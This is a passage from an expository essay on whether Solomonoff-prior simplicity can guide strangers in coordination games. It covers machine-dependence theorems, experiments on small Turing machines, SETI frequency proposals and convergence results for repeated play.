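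- *Theorem 4.8.* If a set has a stationary distribution, so does the set we get by renaming the outputs of all its machines, and the weights carry over unchanged.

A weaker goal is to agree on a class of machines instead of a single one. An option is *canonically simplest* if it is simplest on every reference machine in a class that was chosen without arbitrary choices. Müller's theorem shows that the existence of a stationary distribution cannot pick out such a class. If every machine in one class ranks 1000 first, swapping the names 1000 and 997 gives another class that has an equally good distribution but whose machines all rank 997 first.

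The argument behind these theorems also applies to any other criterion that depends only on which machines can imitate which, and how much extra program length each imitation takes. If such a criterion selects U, it must also select σU, because the two occupy equivalent places in the network of machines. A universal machine can print every string, so σU differs from U whenever σ changes any string, and therefore no such criterion can select exactly one universal machine.

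This is the same kind of result as the one about the nine interchangeable levers, though Müller does not discuss coordination games. The players in that game could coordinate on the tenth lever, but no universal machine stands out in this way, because each has renamed copies that are just as good. There are also infinitely many machines, so the players can't even choose one uniformly at random.

### Criteria that renaming does affect

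Müller goes further and argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because people can choose which string stands for which thing. For example, one physicist might describe a box of gas by listing the positions of the particles before the velocities, and another might list the velocities first. A computable renaming converts one format into the other, but the same state of the gas can have different description lengths in the two formats.

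This broader argument is weaker than the theorems because renaming can change how a machine scores on some criteria, such as size. Suppose σ exchanges the number 1 with a patternless string of a million bits. Any machine that carries out this exchange must contain the million bits in its table, so σU will normally be much larger than U. The smallest universal Turing machine, if it were unique, could therefore be different in kind from all its renamed copies, and Theorems 4.6 to 4.8 do not rule this out.

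But the renamings that matter in a small game add much less to a machine than that. Exchanging the symbols 0 and 1 adds no states or symbols, and it is enough to reverse a choice between two options that players have coded as 0 and 1. Exchanging 1000 and 997 takes some extra rules, though. A defender could say that the players need exactly this asymmetry, but the players would still have to agree that extra rules count against a machine, and on how to count them.

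The most ambitious criterion of this kind uses physics. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes treating the universe itself as the reference machine, and defines a message's complexity as the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. Like the hydrogen line, this appeals to strangers because they all live in the same universe. A device that prints a million patternless bits presumably needs more room than one that prints a single digit, so renaming makes a difference. The paper acknowledges some difficulties with the definition. Two players with a list of ten numbers cannot find the smallest device that prints 997. They also have to agree on which physical marks count as printing it, and the choice between decimal and binary notation could easily change the order of numbers that are close in complexity.

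### The best computer for a given list

A machine could also stand out by how well it performs. Schack (1994), in *Algorithmic information and simplicity in statistical physics*, looked for such a machine because an arbitrary constant in a physical theory seemed unsatisfactory to him. In the theory he was working on, erasing one bit in surroundings at temperature T takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. An observer who records which of several states a system is in must eventually use energy to erase the record, so the length of the shortest record matters.

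Suppose the computer already has a list of the possible states and their probabilities. The average length of the shortest program that picks out the actual state is then at least the entropy of the list,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

and it exceeds H by at most a constant that depends on the computer. Schack constructed an *optimal universal computer*, for which this excess is as small as possible. It works out the Huffman code for the list, which is a prefix code with the shortest possible average length, and reads its program as a codeword. It also needs a codeword that leads to an ordinary universal machine, and it makes room for one by adding a bit to the codeword of the least likely state.

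With ten equally likely levers, H is 3.32 bits. The Huffman code gives six levers 3 bits each and four levers 4 bits each, and Schack's computer lengthens one of the four to 5 bits. The average is 3.5 bits, and no universal computer can achieve a lower one. Six levers tie for the shortest description, and which six depends only on how the procedure breaks ties, not on any property of the levers.

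Schack was dissatisfied with the optimal computer for a related reason. Some states are *intrinsically simple*, meaning that they have a short description whatever their probability. For instance, a few written instructions are enough to prepare a gas that fills only a fraction of its original volume. Schack proved that on any optimal computer, a more probable state never has a longer description than a less probable one. Description length therefore follows probability alone and does not reflect the simplicity of a state that happens to be improbable. This makes the machine that compresses best no use to players who want to match by simplicity.

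His remedy was to let the average description length exceed the Huffman average by up to half a bit. He showed how to modify any universal computer U within that limit so that the average stays below H + 1 and descriptions are at most 3 bits longer than on U. States that are simple on U are therefore also simple on the modified machine.

This works well in physics, where the lists are very long. On a list of about a million equally likely states, the codewords take 20 or 21 bits, so a state with a 15-bit program on U takes at most 18 bits, fewer than any codeword. On the list of ten levers, the modified machine gives two levers 3 bits and the other eight at most 4. A program that goes through U takes at least 4 bits, because the prefix alone takes 3. A short program on U therefore cannot make a lever the simplest, and which two levers get 3 bits depends on how the Huffman procedure breaks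 ties. Schack's construction also starts from an arbitrary U, so it removes the constant from the average but does not determine which U to use.

### The regress

The players have several possible criteria: the fewest states times symbols, the fewest rules, the smallest physical volume and the shortest average description. These can favour different machines, so agreeing to use "the best machine" is not enough. Agreeing to use the simplest criterion doesn't settle the choice either, because a criterion's length depends on the language used to state it. "Fewest rules" takes few words to state if one already has the concept of a Turing machine, but somebody who thinks in lambda calculus would need a longer description. The players would therefore need a further criterion for choosing between criteria, and the same problem would arise in choosing that one.

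The choice of random source in the definition does not cause this trouble. The Solomonoff prior feeds the machine with tosses of a fair coin, but *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2017) showed that one can replace the coin with any computable random source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. The universal machines compatible with that source together produce the same class of priors. Allowing a loaded coin therefore adds no arbitrariness, and requiring a fair one removes none, because any prior obtained with a loaded coin can also be obtained with a fair coin and some universal machine.

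This kind of regress can stop in practice. If both players learned the subject from textbooks that present the same universal machine, each can expect the other to think of that machine, just as two people from New Haven can expect each other to think of Grand Central Station. The machine is then a focal point, possibly a good one. But it is a focal point because of the players' shared education, which they could have used to pick a number directly.

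### Guessing the partner's machine

A player may not need a canonical machine if she has some idea of which one her partner uses. Suppose the options are 1000, 1013 and 997, and she thinks her partner uses machine U, V or W. The table shows how likely she thinks her partner is to use each machine, and how each machine divides its Solomonoff probability among the three options, ignoring other outputs.

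| Machine | Her credence | 1000 | 1013 | 997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| V | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| W | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Weighted average | | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

If her partner simply picks the option that his machine favours, he picks 1000 with probability 0.40 and 997 with probability 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, so she should write 997. She would wrongly write 1000 if she relied on U, the machine she thinks most likely, or on the weighted average of the three priors, which is the kind of average that Müller hoped to construct. The average favours 1000 because U favours it very strongly, while V and W favour 997 only slightly. Her partner's choice depends only on which option his machine ranks first, not on how large the margin is.

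| What she does | What her partner does | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | Anything | 0.33 |
| Writes 1000, following U or the average | Follows his own machine | 0.40 |
| Follows her own machine, drawn with the same odds as his | Follows his own machine | 0.52 |
| Writes 997 | Follows his own machine | 0.60 |
| Writes 997 | Reasons as she does, with the same credences | 1 |

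Players who are uncertain about each other's machines can thus do much better than chance, and can even match every time. This is the most promising result so far for the argument from simplicity, because it doesn't require any machine to be special.

The certain match in the last row depends on the players having similar credences. Suppose she gives U a probability of 0.49, he gives it 0.51, and both divide the rest between V and W. If each expects the other to follow a machine, she writes 997 and he writes 1000, so they are certain to lose even though their credences are nearly the same. Shared credences about machines now replace the shared machine in premise (2), and the players need a reason to expect that they share them.

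The theory of description length alone also cannot supply the credences, because machines that favor different options can be imitated by equally short programs. Ordinary evidence about the partner, such as which programming languages people use or how they write numbers, breaks this symmetry.

### The machine as prior knowledge

Some defenders of the Solomonoff prior do not want a canonical machine. Solomonoff (2009) describes subjectivity, meaning the personal experience that a statistician puts into the system, as a desirable feature and not a "Bug". *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* calls the choice of reference machine arbitrary, but also describes it as natural, on a Bayesian view of learning, for the machine to encode what the observer already knows. An experienced chemist would then use a machine on which the concepts of chemistry have short descriptions.

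Choosing a machine that reflects what we already know is reasonable for somebody who wants to make predictions, because everyone has to start from some prior and a well-informed one saves time. But it risks circularity, because we can make any hypothesis simple by choosing a machine that gives it a one-bit name. A short description is therefore evidence for the hypothesis only if we had an independent reason for choosing that machine. A more radical view treats the choice as an expression of values, reflecting which possible worlds the user cares about most. On that view, there may be no argument that would persuade everyone to use the same machine.

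Either view makes premise (2) harder to defend. If a machine encodes its user's experience, we should expect strangers with different experience to have different machines, without either having made a reasoning mistake. Two exact copies of a reasoner would share a machine and could match by choosing the shortest description, but any other fixed rule they had both inherited would work just as well.

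## What many different machines and observers agree is simple

Two strangers don't need a canonical machine if almost every machine either might use ranks the same option first. Machines built to favour 997 exist, but some options may be simple on nearly all the machines that people build for other purposes. A row of seven zeros seems likely to be one of these options, because most programming languages can produce it with a short loop. Researchers have tested this idea by running enormous numbers of small machines.

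### Running every small machine

Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, ran all 11,019,960,576 Turing machines with four states and two symbols on a blank tape and counted how often each string of 0s and 1s came out. The share of halting runs that print a string estimates its Solomonoff probability, with the machine's table of rules treated as a program. No general method can tell whether a machine will halt, but any machine this small that runs for more than 107 steps is known never to halt.

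About 27 per cent of the runs stopped, producing 1,832 different strings. The strings 0 and 1 each made up 20.5 per cent of the outputs, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 each made up 10.2 per cent. Longer strings were much rarer. At each length from three to seven bits, the two constant strings (all 0s and all 1s) were the most common.

*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) extends the method to the 26.6 trillion machines with five states. It uses symmetries to skip many of them and stops each run after 500 steps. The table compares the two rankings of the 128 seven-bit strings. Each string shares its place with its mirror image and its complement (the string with 0s and 1s exchanged).

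| Place | Four states | Five states |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0000000 and 1111111 | 0000000 and 1111111 |
| Second | 0101010 and 1010101 | 0000001 and its three variants |
| Third | 0000001 and its three variants | 0101010 and 1010101 |
| Last | 0001011 and its three variants | 0001011 and its three variants |

The rankings agree at the very top and the very bottom, and they already differ in second place.

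The margins are small. Delahaye and Zenil convert frequencies into bits by taking −log₂, as the coding theorem suggests. On the four-state machines, the constant seven-bit strings take 18.03 bits and the alternating ones 18.68, a margin of 0.65 bits. 000 is simpler than 001 by only 0.05 bits. The invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that margins this small will hold from one machine to another, so any agreement between different kinds of machine is a finding about those machines.

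*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) objects to the conversion itself. The experiments deal with complexities below about 20 bits, and the unknown constant in the coding theorem is probably much larger than that. The theorem only limits the error, which can differ from string to string and so change their order. Delahaye and Zenil had argued that the order should not be affected, because the constant is common to all strings. It is safer to treat the results as a ranking by Solomonoff probability, which players could use directly, than as a ranking by shortest program.

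### Other kinds of machine

Turing machines with four and five states are similar, so comparing them with machines of another design is a harder test. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

In *Towards a stable definition*, Delahaye and Zenil compared how strings rank under the 4,096 two-state Turing machines and under the 256 elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once, each according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. For strings of three bits, both rankings begin 000, 111, 010, 101, 100, and only the last three places differ. Delahaye and Zenil then merged each string with its mirror image and complement, reasoning that these should be equally complex. After merging, the correlation between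 the rankings was 1 for strings of two or three bits, dropped to 0.44 at six bits and rose again to 0.80 at twelve.

Merging is reasonable for studying complexity, but it hides the fact that players who treat 000 and 111 as equally simple still have to pick one. On the Turing machines, 000 had a frequency of 0.436 and 111 had 0.435.

An experiment with larger machines found much less agreement. In *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, Zenil and Delahaye (2009) sampled 2,000 each of Turing machines, cellular automata and Post tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. They cut the outputs into equal-length pieces and ranked the pieces by frequency. For four-bit pieces, the correlation between Turing machines and cellular automata was 0.37, and tag systems had almost no correlation with either. For seven-bit pieces, all three correlations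 were below 0.04. However, in *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017) report that rankings correlate even across models too weak to be universal, such as 40,000 context-free grammars (sets of rules for generating strings).

The most informative test used IMP2, a small programming language with variables, loops and conditions. Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024), in *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*, designed the language, proved that it satisfies the invariance theorem, and ran all of its programs of up to 40 bits, about 2.2 trillion in total.

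| Models compared | Strings ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machines with 3 and 4 states | 128 strings of up to 7 bits | 0.98 |
| Two-state Turing machines and elementary cellular automata | Merged strings, 2 to 12 bits | 0.44 to 1 |
| Samples of Turing machines and cellular automata | Pieces of 4 bits | 0.37 |
| Samples of Turing machines and cellular automata | Pieces of 7 bits | 0.03 |
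| Four-state Turing machines and IMP2 | All strings of up to 6 bits | 0.85 |
| Four-state Turing machines and IMP2 | Strings of one length (3, 4, 5 or 6 bits) | 0.0 |

The last two rows come from the same data. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues explain that the overall correlation is high only because shorter strings are more frequent in both models. When they held length fixed, they found no correlation.

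The zeros come from the way IMP2's output is turned into strings. An IMP2 program computes numbers, and a fixed list converts them: 0 stands for the empty string, 1 for "0", 2 for "1", 3 for "00", and so on up to 7 for "000" and 14 for "111". Small numbers are easier to compute, so the strings' frequencies follow the order of the list closely. Among three-bit strings, the list has 000 first and 111 last. The Turing machines rank every string level with its complement, while the list places the two equally far from opposite ends of the strings of that length. If IMP2 followed the list exactly, each agreement between the two rankings would cancel a disagreement, and the correlation would be zero.

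IMP2 therefore breaks the tie between 000 and 111 in favour of 000, but only because its designers listed 0 before 1. The reverse order would have been just as easy to use and would have favoured 111. So Müller's objection about renaming outputs applies even to a language that nobody designed to illustrate it.

Rank correlation is also a poor guide for players, because their success depends only on whether their machines rank the same string first. Suppose two machines rank the 128 seven-bit strings identically, except that one puts 0000000 first and 1111111 second and the other reverses them. The rank correlation is 0.999994, but two players who each write down the string their own machine ranks first are certain to lose.

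### A shared starting point

Agreement between models would be stronger evidence if the models were independent, but the Turing machines and cellular automata in these studies all use two symbols and a row of cells, and they all start from a uniform or nearly uniform background. A Turing machine that only moves along a blank tape and then stops leaves a constant string, so this setup favours constant strings. The experimenters also ran every machine on a background of 0s and again on a background of 1s, or filled in the results by symmetry, to avoid favouring either symbol, so the tie between 0 and 1 is part of the design.

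Some evidence comes from outside this family. Zenil and Delahaye also cut up 100 files from a hard drive, and the most frequent four-bit pieces were again 1111 and 0000, at 9.3 per cent each, compared with 6.25 per cent if all sixteen pieces were equally common. The files had not started from a blank tape, although people and computers had produced them.

In *Towards a stable definition*, Delahaye and Zenil hope to base a definition on such agreement. They conjecture that as the machines get larger, the rankings from Turing machines and cellular automata converge to the same limit, and they propose to call a model *natural* if it nearly preserves that order. This would exclude machines built to favour a particular string. But a model that disagrees, as IMP2 does, would count as unnatural by definition, and the result would depend on which models are used as the standard. Leyva-Acosta and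 colleagues leave open whether something in IMP2's design makes it less natural or whether it would need many more programs to converge.

Players who share a taste in machine design can rely on it. Two programmers trained on similar languages, for example, can reasonably expect each other to find 0000000 simple. They could expect the same of a partner from a wholly separate tradition only if there were a reason for any tradition to arrive at the same ideas.

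### Ideas with no simple rivals

Minsky (1985) offers such a reason in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had examined Turing machines in order, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data, and most fell into a loop. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one longer, which is a form of counting.

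Minsky inferred a *sparseness principle*: when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical. There are only a few small sets of rules, and each has a vast number of consequences, so there is usually no slightly different small set that produces slightly different consequences. His example is a number system without 4. If 2 plus 2 is 5, then 5 must be even, and so must 7 and 9. Once the other properties are made consistent, only the names of the numbers have changed. Any mind that develops by trying simple processes first would therefore find ordinary arithmetic long before any rival.

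If this is right, counting has the large margin that strings like 000 lack, and the choice of machine would matter little. But Minsky gives no figure for how complicated the simplest rival is, and he searched only one kind of machine. He calls his own arguments "very weak" and expects sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can have many variations.

Minsky also applies the principle to words. Two people could mean different things by "green" without noticing, but one meaning would probably be much more complicated, so both would learn the simpler one. This would answer the puzzle about grue, and about levers called Leght and Rift, if both people's minds measured simplicity in roughly the same way, as premise (2) assumes.

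Agreement on arithmetic also isn't enough to settle on a number. It helps in the game where strangers write any positive whole number, because everyone who can count can follow the rule "take the smallest". It helps less with physical quantities such as radio frequencies, which we measure in cycles per second, because another civilisation has no reason to use seconds.

### Choosing a frequency for a stranger

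The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, is an attempt to find a partner about whom nothing is known. In *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, Cocconi and Morrison (1959) assumed that some distant society wants new societies to notice its signal. They expected the sender to use radio, because planetary atmospheres absorb much of the rest of the spectrum. Searching the whole radio band for a weak signal would have been very difficult, so they looked for a frequency that both sides could guess. They proposed the hydrogen line at 1,420 megahertz (MHz), which is known everywhere and lies in the most favourable part of the band. They also expected radio astronomers anywhere to build sensitive receivers for it early on.

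*Counting on Beauty* (2008) calls the hydrogen line the most "parsimonious" proposal, provided that every civilisation has the concept of hydrogen. Astronomers still take the line into account. A pilot survey with the Allen Telescope Array, described in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026), deliberately included the line's frequency, 1,420 MHz, in its band.

But the line is a bad frequency to transmit on for the same reasons that it is easy to guess. *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (2023) argues that radio astronomers would consider it the worst possible frequency, because hydrogen throughout the Galaxy emits and absorbs there and any intelligent civilisation would keep the band clear for astronomy.

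One remedy is to multiply the hydrogen frequency by a mathematical constant, which moves the signal away from the noise and marks it as artificial. *A Test for the Interstellar Contact Channel Hypothesis in SETI* (Blair, Norris and colleagues, 1991) reports a search at π times the hydrogen frequency, which is about 4,462 MHz according to *Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence with the Square Kilometre Array* (2014). Multiplying by e or starting from the hydroxyl line gives other candidates. Blair and a colleague published a list of such frequencies in 1993, which has 55 entries according to *Interstellar Communication Channel Search of 49 Target Stars*.

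Another approach is to do without any particular atom. Max Planck proposed units based only on constants of nature, and wrote that they would keep their meaning for extraterrestrial cultures. Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, built a set of frequencies from them:

ν = αⁿ / (2π t_P), for whole numbers n.

Here t_P is the Planck time, which combines the gravitational constant, the speed of light and Planck's constant. The corresponding frequency is far too high for any telescope to detect. Each multiplication by the fine-structure constant α, a pure number close to 1/137, lowers the frequency. It falls in the range of visible light at n = 13, and is 26.158 gigahertz (GHz) at n = 15 and 190.89 MHz at n = 16.

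Wright considers this one of the proposals that use the fewest symbols and constants, but he also lists the choices behind it. Physicists often write Planck's constant as ħ, which is h divided by 2π, while astronomers tend to prefer h, and the two give different frequencies. The base could be e instead of α. The definition of α uses the electron's charge, although quarks have charges one third as large. Other traditions might include extra factors of 2, 3 or π.

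| Proposal | Frequency | Choices that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen line | 1,420 MHz | Which atom or molecule; on the line or beside it |
| π times hydrogen | 4,462 MHz | Which line; π, e or another multiple |
| Planck units | 190.89 MHz, 26.158 GHz and others | h or ħ; α or e; which charge; which n |
| Rydberg version, from the electron's mass | 1,278 MHz and others | Which power of α; factors of 2 |

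*Alternative Standard Frequencies for Interstellar Communication* (2017) starts from the time light needs to circle a hydrogen atom, multiplies the corresponding frequency by α four times, and arrives at 2,556.8 MHz. Wright notes that this is exactly twice one of the frequencies in his Rydberg version. That factor of 2 would have been enough for two people working from the same physics to miss each other.

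All the proposals also require a *reference frame*, because motion shifts a signal's frequency. Cocconi and Morrison allowed for a shift of about 300 kilohertz either way, which is 600,000 channels at the Allen survey's one-hertz resolution. A sender can correct for their planet's motion, but has to choose what to measure it against. Blair and colleagues arranged their 1,280 channels to cover three frames: the centres of mass of the solar system and the target star's system, and the centre of the Earth. Wright discusses four, including the cosmic microwave background and the centre of mass of the Galaxy. He also gives five versions of his frequencies, so there are twenty variants for each value of n.

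Wright suggests that a measure of parsimony common to all traditions in physics and mathematics might settle such choices, and hopes that complexity theory could help find one. But complexity theory has the same difficulty, because its measure of parsimony depends on the choice of reference machine.

### What a shared shortlist is worth

The machines and the astronomers agree on short lists much better than they agree on a first choice. Suppose two players face n options and both regard the same k of them as simple. If each chooses at random from those k, they both choose any particular one with probability 1/k². There are k ways to match, so the chance of matching is

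k × (1/k²) = 1/k,

compared with 1/n if they choose from all the options. For the strings of seven bits, a shortlist of the two constant strings raises the chance from 1/128 to 1/2. Picking out one string from 128 takes seven bits of information, and the shortlist supplies six of them. The players lack only the last bit, which says whether to write zeros or ones.

Both players also have to end the list at the same point. If one player picks at random from k options and the other from l, with m options in common, they match with probability m/(kl). If each player adds the second-placed group from the earlier table, one using the four-state ranking and the other the five-state ranking, their lists have four and six strings and share only the two constant ones. The chance of matching then falls from 1/2 to 2/24, or 1/12.

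Players may do better by each writing the first item on their own machine's ranking, but only if they have some reason to expect those items to match. If they match with probability c, this beats choosing at random from the k options on the shortlist when c is greater than 1/k. With ten options, a 20 per cent chance of a match would double the players' chance of success.

In SETI, each side can also use several frequencies at once. The table gives the chance of at least one match if both sides choose at random from the same list, ignoring noise and distance. The first row uses the width of the Allen survey's band, and the second counts each of the 55 frequencies in three reference frames.

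| What both sides choose from | One channel each | Three channels each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion channels of one hertz | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 146 million |
| 55 frequencies in 3 frames | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| 55 frequencies in an agreed frame | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| 10 frequencies in an agreed frame | 10% | 71% |

Modern receivers can cover billions of channels at once, so astronomers have less need to guess a frequency. Wright explains that a shortlist still helps, because an astronomer who checks only two or three frequencies can take much weaker signals seriously without sifting through many false alarms.

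Wright finds no strong argument that his frequencies are better than the earlier ones, but concludes that adding them to the list can only help. He compares the search to a 2006 American television programme in which teams had to find each other in New York without communicating. They did so within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square. His conclusion holds for searchers who can visit one landmark after another or listen on many channels. But when each player gets only one choice, every option added to a shared shortlist lowers their chance of matching, for example from 1/10 to 1/11.

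## Repeated play: when the choice of machine stops mattering

In most of the games so far, the players choose only once. If they play many rounds and see each other's choices, each can use the record to predict the other's next move. Using one reference machine instead of another then adds at most a fixed amount to the total prediction error, however long the record grows. This is the usual reason for calling machine-dependence harmless.

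### A bound on the total error

Suppose a player uses the sequence version of the Solomonoff prior to predict an endless sequence, such as the levers her partner pulls, and a program of K bits makes her reference machine U print the whole sequence. Her error in a round is the probability she gives to anything other than the symbol that comes next. Her errors over all rounds add up to at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K.

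To prove this, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities she gives to the correct symbols. Multiplying the first n of them gives the prior probability of the first n symbols. That probability is at least 2^(−K), because coin tosses produce the K-bit program with probability 2^(−K), and the program prints those symbols. Therefore

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≥ 2^(−K),

and taking logarithms gives

(−ln p₁) + (−ln p₂) + … + (−ln pₙ) ≤ K ln 2.

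The error in round t is 1 − p_t, which is never larger than −ln p_t, so the errors also add up to at most K ln 2. This bound does not depend on n, so it holds for a game of any length.

A similar argument limits the number of wrong guesses. If she always guesses the symbol she considers most likely, then whenever she is wrong, she had given the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2. Each wrong guess therefore at least halves the product above. Since the product cannot fall below 2^(−K), she makes at most K wrong guesses.

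### Two hundred bits in a short game

Suppose another player predicts the same sequence on a machine V that needs 200 bits to imitate U. The sequence has a program of at most K + 200 bits on V, so the bound rises by 200 × ln 2, or about 139 units of error. One unit is the error from a round in which the player gives the correct symbol zero probability. The 200-bit constant is a modest assumption, since it is smaller than any of the interpreters measured earlier.

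If the sequence has a 20-bit program on U, the total error is at most 13.9 on U and 152.5 on V. The table shows what these bounds guarantee in games of different lengths.

| Rounds | Largest possible average error on U | Largest possible average error on V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 |

The bound guarantees nothing on either machine in a game of one or ten rounds, because the total error cannot exceed ten units anyway. Leike and Hutter similarly note that a player might guess wrong every time if the shortest program for the sequence has more bits than the game has rounds. The choice of machine can still matter noticeably over a thousand rounds, but it hardly matters over a hundred thousand.

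These are worst cases, and two natural machines may differ much less. But a far smaller constant is enough to ruin a short game. Suppose the partner always pulls Left, and consider a machine that reads its input in pairs of bits and counts the 11s before the first different pair. If the count k is below ten, the machine prints Left k times and then Right forever. If the first ten pairs are all 11, it runs U on the rest of the input. The machine is universal and needs only 20 bits to imitate U.

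A random pair differs from 11 three times out of four, so a player with this machine gives Right a probability of at least 3/4 until she has seen ten Lefts. She therefore guesses wrong in all ten rounds. After the tenth Left, only the programs that run U are consistent with the record, so she predicts exactly as if she had used U from the start. Her choice of machine loses her every round of a ten-round game, but only 1 per cent of the rounds in a thousand-round game.

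### In what sense different priors converge

On a computable sequence, the total error is finite for every universal machine, so the errors shrink towards zero. Players with different machines therefore end up making the same predictions. If a partner chooses partly at random, and a computable random process generates the choices, the predictions converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities of that process.

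A weaker kind of agreement holds on every sequence, whether or not anything computable generates it. Suppose we score each round by −log₂ of the probability a player gave to the symbol that occurred. The player's total score is −log₂ of their prior probability for the whole record. By the invariance theorem, two players' totals differ by at most the larger of their two translation constants. If both constants are 200 bits, neither player can ever get more than 200 bits ahead.

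But bounded scores do not guarantee that the predictions converge. Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. The two can keep disagreeing as long as neither is right much more often than the other. This never happens on a computable sequence, but it becomes relevant in a game when the partner is also a Solomonoff predictor, because no program computes such a partner's predictions.

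### Convergent or computable, but not both

Two well-known problems with the prior are that someone has to choose a machine and that nobody can compute the prior. Convergence is a reply to the first, and the usual reply to the second is to use a computable approximation. Neth's dilemma is that these replies undermine each other, because the convergence theorem applies to the exact priors, not to their approximations.

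The reason comes from Putnam's argument about computable predictors. The sequence that defeats such a predictor loses at least half of its prior probability with each symbol, so every computable prior rules out some computable sequence. Different approximations can rule out different sequences, so one player may be able to learn a pattern that the other never will.

For example, suppose one player considers only fair coin tosses and patterns that repeat after at most three rounds, while another also allows patterns that repeat after four or five. Their partner pulls Left four times and Right once, over and over. The second player soon predicts every pull. None of the first player's patterns fits, so she concludes that the partner is tossing coins and gives each lever a probability of 1/2 from then on. The players therefore disagree more after seeing more evidence. Neth uses Nielsen and Stewart's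 2018 theorem to show that this can happen whenever one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out. The player whose prior allows more must then give some probability to the two of them ending in maximal disagreement.

Neth considers requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences. This would restore convergence but build in an assumption about which patterns occur, and the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Two players who shared the assumption could benefit from it, but strangers would need to have one more thing in common. A defender could also say that a player's real beliefs follow the exact prior, and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that any physical agent can have beliefs that no program can compute.

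### A prior that prevents learning

The error bound applies to someone who only watches. A player who acts must also judge what would happen if she acted differently, and her record may contain no evidence about that. Leike and Hutter give a severe example, the *dogmatic prior*, which makes an agent follow an arbitrary policy because it expects the alternatives to be worse.

The construction starts with any universal prior ξ over environments and any computable policy, such as "always pull Left". Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 for ever after the first departure from it. The dogmatic prior is

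ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It is still universal, because it gives some weight to everything that ξ does.

While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so what she sees never changes their relative weights. The weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, or about 0.91 and 0.09 when ε = 0.1. Departing from the policy would bring no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so she values it at no more than about 0.09. As long as she expects more than 0.1 from pulling Left, she never tries the other lever.

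Suppose her partner pulls Left at random one time in five and Right the rest of the time. She learns, correctly, to expect 0.2 a round from Left. Right would earn her 0.8, but she stays with Left however long the game lasts. Her predictions of what she sees are just as good as those of a player who uses ξ, so the error bound still holds. She is wrong only about the lever she does not pull. The weight of ξ in the new prior is 1/20, which corresponds to a translation constant of just over four bits in that direction, so a small constant does not prevent this mistake.

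Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy in a game with a fixed number of rounds, some universal prior makes it the only optimal policy. They also construct an *indifference prior*, under which all policies are equally good. For a game with two levers, the prior's machine reads one extra bit per round and uses these bits to scramble the agent's actions, which then seem to make no difference to what happens. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because even its shortest program has more bits than the game has rounds.

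This danger is smaller for a player who knows the rules of a coordination game. If she can see her partner's pulls and knows that he doesn't react to hers, she can work out what reward Right would have given without trying it. But a partner who is also trying to match does react to her pulls, and she can learn how only by varying them.

### Learners who model each other

When both players learn, each tries to predict someone who acts on predictions about her. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play in an infinitely repeated game approaches an ε-equilibrium if each player gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses and plays optimally given her beliefs. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only her own strategy. The condition on beliefs is called a *grain of truth*.

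The condition is hard to satisfy. A set of hypotheses has to contain the best replies to beliefs about its own members, or else two learners who use it will each follow a strategy the other has ruled out. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in any single round by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until somebody defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the set has a grain of truth. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last move, some best replies fall outside the set.

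Solomonoff predictors have the same difficulty. Their hypotheses cover everything computable, but the predictors themselves are not computable. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, but two equal players cannot each be more powerful than the other.

Their solution gives all players access to a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output. The programs can use the oracle themselves, so a program could query which of two outputs it is more likely to produce, and then produce the other. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering such a query at random. If each answer has probability 1/2, the program produces each output half the time, and neither answer is wrong. The set of strategies that programs can compute with the oracle includes all computable strategies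 and the optimal replies to beliefs about the whole set. No program can compute the oracle exactly, but one can approximate it ever more closely, though it can never compute how close the approximation is.

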